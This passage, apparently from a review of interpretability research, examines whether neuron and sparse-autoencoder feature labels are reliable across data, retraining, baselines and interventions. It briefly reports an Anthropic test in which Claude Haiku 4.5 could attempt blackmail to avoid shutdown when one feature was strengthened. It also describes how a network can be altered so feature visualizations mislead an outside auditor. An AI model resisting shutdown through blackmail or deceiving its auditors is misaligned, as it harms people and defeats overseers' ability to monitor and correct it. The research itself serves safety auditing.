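An online participant sees a handful of pictures and cannot test a guess. Researchers and AI agents studying a language model can read many passages, change the text, and check whether the neuron responds as they expect. Cammarata long overlooked the V shape in the cat-and-car neuron, so a participant who saw its images once would probably have missed it too. With more patience or better tools, people may come to understand some units that they fail to understand in a quick test.

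Text features are also easier to label than visual ones, because the input is already in words, as with a neuron that responds to "pr" words. The researchers who rated the transformer layers found that vision features were often hard to describe in words, even when the photographs made the pattern clear. A model could therefore seem harder to read because its features are visual, regardless of its size.

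The language-model results also have measurement problems. As its subtitle states, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automated interpretability scores to choices in the scoring pipeline. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) concerns structural shortcuts in the data used to evaluate explanations. Such shortcuts could let a scorer do well without using the explanation, much as participants used the corn. Without a baseline like the one Colin and colleagues measured, it is hard to tell how much of a high score is due to the explanation.

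Few language-model studies vary size while keeping the method fixed. Venkatesh did this for circuits, measuring how many attention heads a task depends on, and found no consistent effect of size. Readability metrics for smaller models related to Steerling improved with computing power, but they measured how well a built-in list of concepts works. Neither study shows whether people find the units of larger models easier to understand.

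A larger model has many more units to interpret, even if each one stays as readable as before. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing a single middle layer of Kimi K3 would cost nearly $10 million.

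## Does a readable unit do what its label says?

Readability tests, however extensive, measure only how readable a layer's units are, not whether their labels are right. Suppose the nine photographs that activate a channel most strongly all show floppy ears. In another collection, the top nine might show folded leather gloves. Or the channel might respond to ears but have no effect on the "labrador" score. A sparse feature for ears might also vanish when someone retrains the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers have tested for each of these problems, mostly since 2021.

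### One neuron in several collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The questions that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber. In novels, they described people taking things out of bags and pockets. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

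To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction, and some random sentences. The annotators didn't know which was which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of those made of random sentences. Across four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. The samples were small (25 sets for neurons and 33 for random directions), but the gap between both of these groups and the sets of random sentences is too large to be chance.

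The researchers attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It puts similar sentences close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences furthest in any given direction are therefore likely to be neighbours that share a topic. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in one country might all be in a fishing village, and those in another might all be in a ski resort, even though "north" has nothing to do with fishing or skiing.

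Some directions did have a more general meaning. Within a single collection, about a quarter of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. But only 7.4% of pairs showed one in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

BERT is an old model, and this study used one activation per sentence, while most recent work examines every token in a varied collection of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that predict a particular next word are less likely to produce the illusion. It draws the top examples for each neuron from at least two kinds of text, but acknowledges that a neuron could still be misleading if its strongest activations occurred in only one kind.

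A varied sample can still be far too small. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), OpenAI based its labels for GPT-2 XL on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, or 3.84 million tokens, and gave GPT-4 only the top five excerpts for each neuron. Kimi K2's training data were about four million times as large. Even the ten billion tokens that Goodfire searched would be less than a thousandth of that data. If a neuron had a second meaning that came up once in ten million tokens, a sample the size of OpenAI's would have only about a one-in-three chance of containing it. So for the largest models, even a label that is well supported by the sample is a guess about how the unit behaves on other text.

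### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

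If high scores depended on what a network had learned, the random copies should have scored badly. Their scores were noticeably lower in the smallest models, but in Pythia-6.9B they overlapped with the trained network's.

A network with random weights still turns the word "dog" into the same list of numbers every time, and later layers preserve traces of that list. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word, and the label "the word dog" will be correct. In a control experiment, the researchers gave each token new random numbers every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. So the labels for the random networks accurately described the text, but not anything learned in training.

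Features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. An average label score does not show this difference. Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and made parts of the SAE random instead. One version kept its random starting directions throughout training. Another could adjust them, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting directions stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these restricted SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones:

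| | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The SAEs in the adjustable version could still have learned a good deal. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees, so a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The version with fixed directions is a stricter baseline, and its label scores also stayed high.

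The same researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This agrees with the finding in Claude 3 Sonnet that rare concepts often have no feature of their own.

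### How many features survive retraining

If SAEs find a layer's true features, SAEs trained from different random starting values (seeds) should find mostly the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features, while SAEs with 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the others.

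Shared features tended to have better labels, but some unshared features also had very good labels. A feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had a label score of 0.865, but its closest match in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A good label therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, and found that a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in any other run. This is far higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the test was easier, because it compared only the directions and not the encoder weights. The model, the layer and the dictionary size also differed. The type of SAE mattered too, as these results for GPT-2 show:

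| Type of SAE | Features active at once | Variance explained | Features found in at least 95% of other runs | Features found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Better reconstruction came with less stable features. More training helped at first, but about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after ten billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

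The unstable features seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features from the reconstruction and, in a separate test, removed four times as many unstable ones, which are active less often. Removing the stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more. The labels of unstable features also referred to fragments of words far more often (38.9% of these labels contained "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features). But these results are averages, which can hide effects on rare behaviour.

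Unstable features can still reflect structure in the activations. Those from different runs lay in roughly the same part of activation space, although their directions differed. In an artificial example, Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 features in a single plane, and the SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently each time. This fits the idea that SAEs cut continuous shapes into arbitrary slices, although the researchers don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

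Retraining SAEs also reveals a problem that label scores miss. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could still score well, but the share of features that were stable across retraining fell sharply.

### Metrics that disagree

Agreement between several measures of interpretability would be some reassurance that they measure the same thing. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, checked whether such measures agree for SAEs trained on vision models. They first adapted the scoring method that OpenAI used on GPT-2 XL, replacing tokens with captions. A captioning model describes the textures, shapes and colours in each square of a 4 × 4 grid over an image. A language model labels a feature from the captions for five images that activate it strongly, then predicts its activation in every square of five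 more such images and five random ones. The score is again the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Shuffling the captions reduced the average score from 0.35 to about zero, so the method depends on what is in the squares. In a study with 16 participants, scores based on people's predictions correlated with the model's at 0.62. But the study covered only 14 images and two features, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

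The researchers then compared 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and image collection. All reconstructed the activations well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance, but their average label scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Another measure, the monosemanticity score, is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another. The combination with the best label score had a monosemanticity score of only 0.001, and the one with the highest monosemanticity score (0.106) had a label score of 0.16. Neither measure correlated strongly with the other or with any standard metric.

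Some of this disagreement may come from the SAEs themselves. About half of all features were active at once in the ReLU versions and a fifth in the TopK versions, so neither was very sparse. Only the third type, with 0.8% active, resembled a typical SAE, and its label scores were between 0.28 and 0.43. The monosemanticity score also seems to depend on the image collection. For every pairing of SAE and vision model, it was highest on a collection that contains only birds, where any two pictures are likely to look alike whatever the feature responds to. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captions lose visual detail, so a low label score may result from the captioning.

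### Checking features against annotated concepts

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used images in which people had already marked the relevant concepts, such as the colour and pattern of each part of a bird. For each concept, they looked for the SAE feature that was active on the right images, as measured by the F1 score:

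F1 = 2 × images with both / (images with the feature active + images with the concept)

Suppose a feature is active on 40 images, 60 images show a striped belly, and 30 are in both groups. The F1 score is then 2 × 30 / (40 + 60), or 0.6. Because SAEs often split a concept across several features, the method can also combine up to three features and count the concept as detected if any is active.

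A feature might match "striped belly" only because striped birds tend to appear against a certain background. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one property at a time, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and discarded failed edits by hand. They then checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should:

score = average change for the added concept − average change for the removed concept

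For example, if the features for "spotted" switch on in 40 of 100 such edits and off in 5, their average change is 0.35. If the features for "plain" switch on in 10 and off in 30, their average change is −0.20. The score is the difference between these averages, 0.55, and a perfect score would be 2.

The researchers also ran each metric on an untrained SAE and on random activations. The F1 match dropped clearly, and the editing score fell almost to zero. The monosemanticity score hardly changed, which is another reason not to rely on it. Another metric, which measures how well an SAE preserves which images are close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

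The matching and editing scores didn't always rise together. As TopK dictionaries for bird images grew, the match improved up to 2,048 features, but the editing score peaked early and then fell sharply. Moderate sizes gave the best balance. This result may not carry over to language models, because the largest dictionary tested had 4,096 features, while one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million. The annotations, like any fixed list of concepts, also leave things out.

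### Changing a unit and watching the result

Editing images tests what activates a feature, but not what the feature does. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran an early test that also intervened on the units themselves. They checked whether each labelled neuron in GPT-2 XL was active for all mentions of the concept in its GPT-4 label and for nothing else, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the labels that GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy". Goodfire's later descriptions were much better at predicting activations accurately enough to repair a model, but only for strong activations.

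In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) strengthened or weakened individual features in a vision model and used a decoder to turn the altered activations back into pictures. Judging by the images that activated it most, one feature seemed to represent pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's position or a bird in flight. Strengthening it turned the tail white without changing the bird's pose.

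The team tested whether such pictures help to predict a feature's behaviour. They gave a language model an explanation of a feature and two new images that were similar overall, and asked it to pick the image that activated the feature more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Explanation | Birds and cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written label | 59–63% | 71–74% |
| Images with high activation | 61–67% | 72–75% |
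| Images with high and low activation | 68–73% | 74–77% |
| The same, plus decoded pictures | 69–75% | 74–76% |

Written labels gave the lowest accuracy, and for fine distinctions between birds or cars they were not much better than guessing. Adding images with low activation improved accuracy by 2 to 7 points. The decoded pictures improved it by less than 2 points in seven of the eight comparisons and slightly reduced it in the other.

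The interventions weren't fully reliable, either. Attempts to raise or lower a feature moved it in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time for individual image patches, and 87.0% of the time for the token that summarises the whole image. A decoder may also add its own associations, and a change in a decoded picture doesn't show that the feature affects the model's decisions.

In May 2026, Anthropic tested two features with nearly identical descriptions that were active while one of its models worked out the colour of grass. Both responded to the word "green" and to code about green things, and both promoted green-related words. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second was connected to later features for the numerical colour codes used in web design. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the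 second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. "Green" was a fair description of both features, but a reader couldn't tell from it which one the model would use for a particular question.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

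| Information about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Top examples and its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using top examples, the usual basis for a label, was barely better than guessing. Using the connections helped, but the best score was still far from 0, and ten groups are too few to measure the improvement precisely. The groups were also deliberately difficult, so labels may be a better guide to features that don't closely resemble another.

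Anthropic compared several features related to desperation in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Strengthening one feature made the model attempt blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. A safety auditor who chose a feature by its label could easily have monitored the wrong one.

### Feature visualizations that mislead

Synthetic images don't depend on a narrow collection of text or images, but someone with access to a network can make them display almost anything, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes*. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that recognises whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image still being generated. For photographs, a unit in the last layer still responded to its own class, such as feathers. During feature visualization, it responded to something else,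 such as doughnuts, so the synthetic image showed a doughnut. Rearranging the synthetic images for the whole last layer in this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in a middle layer of ResNet-50 produce almost the same image, with no change in accuracy.

Few developers are likely to sabotage their own networks, although one might want to deceive an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated a synthetic image for each class and compared its activations with those of real photographs. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for the synthetic "cat" image were hardly more similar to those for cat photographs than to those for photographs of unrelated things. The similarity to cat photographs rose only in the last third.

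The researchers tested synthetic images for the final layer, so their result doesn't directly show that images for middle units are wrong. In earlier experiments, people who saw such images could predict a middle unit's behaviour far better than chance. But the researchers also proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, knowing where its response is highest and lowest can't guarantee good predictions for other inputs. Two units could respond most strongly to the same image and still respond in opposite ways to almost every photograph. They recommend using feature visualization to suggest ideas about what a unit does, and other methods to confirm them.

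### How far a causal claim reaches

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a claim about a mechanism generalises only as far as the causal evidence for it. They divide the possible questions into three levels, here applied to a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|
| Do these activations go together with refusals? | One can predict refusal from this layer. |
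| Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal on the prompts tested. |
| Would changing them have made the model refuse this particular request? | They made the difference in this case. |

Evidence for one level doesn't establish the next. A high-scoring label is evidence for the first level, since it predicts when a feature is active but not what the feature does. Anthropic's experiment with the word "green" is evidence for the second. It supports a claim about the prompts and kind of suppression tested, but it doesn't show that this feature is the model's only way of naming colours, because the model might reach the same answer by another route elsewhere.

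Even the result of an intervention may fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but testing them with a magnet will. Similarly, if politeness and formality always change together in the test prompts, no result on those prompts can show which of the two a feature represents.

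Joshi and colleagues checked how common overstatement is by comparing the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, though this depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". They attribute the gaps to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

A researcher can run a network again on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The view that claims about individual cases are largely unverifiable without additional controlled data therefore seems too pessimistic in this respect. The harder problem is deciding what counts as removing a concept, and what should stay fixed while removing it.

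The pragmatic reply is that a method needs no further justification if it works on a well-chosen task. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on the task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the task but fail in real use. They give the example of SAE-based classifiers that do well on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data.

The table compares test results for the main kinds of unit. "Not faced" means that tests appear to be missing or very rare. Sizes are in parameters.

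| Unit | New data | Random baseline | Retraining or refitting | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Failed in BERT (110 million) | Passed in AlexNet (about 60 million), failed in BERT | Not needed, as there is no second model to fit | Failed for GPT-2 XL's 2023 labels (1.5 billion), passed for strong activations in Qwen3.6 (35 billion) |
| Sparse features, text | Single examples only | Label scores failed in Pythia (6.9 billion) | Mixed: 30% shared in Llama 3 (8 billion) | Mixed in Claude models (size undisclosed) |
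| Sparse features, images | Not faced | Passed with annotated concepts in CLIP (about 300 million) | Little evidence | Mixed in DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 |
| Curved surfaces | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced | Passed for weekdays, failed for times between them (7–8 billion) |
| Circuits | Passed for one bracket circuit in a small sparse model | Passed in vision transformers such as DINOv2 | Not faced | Passed in selected cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku (size undisclosed) |
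| Directions fitted to human concepts | Not faced | Passed in GoogLeNet (6.8 million) | Mixed: scores can vary between fits | Estimated from gradients only, in GoogLeNet |
| Concepts built in by training | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced | Mixed in Steerling-8B (8 billion) |
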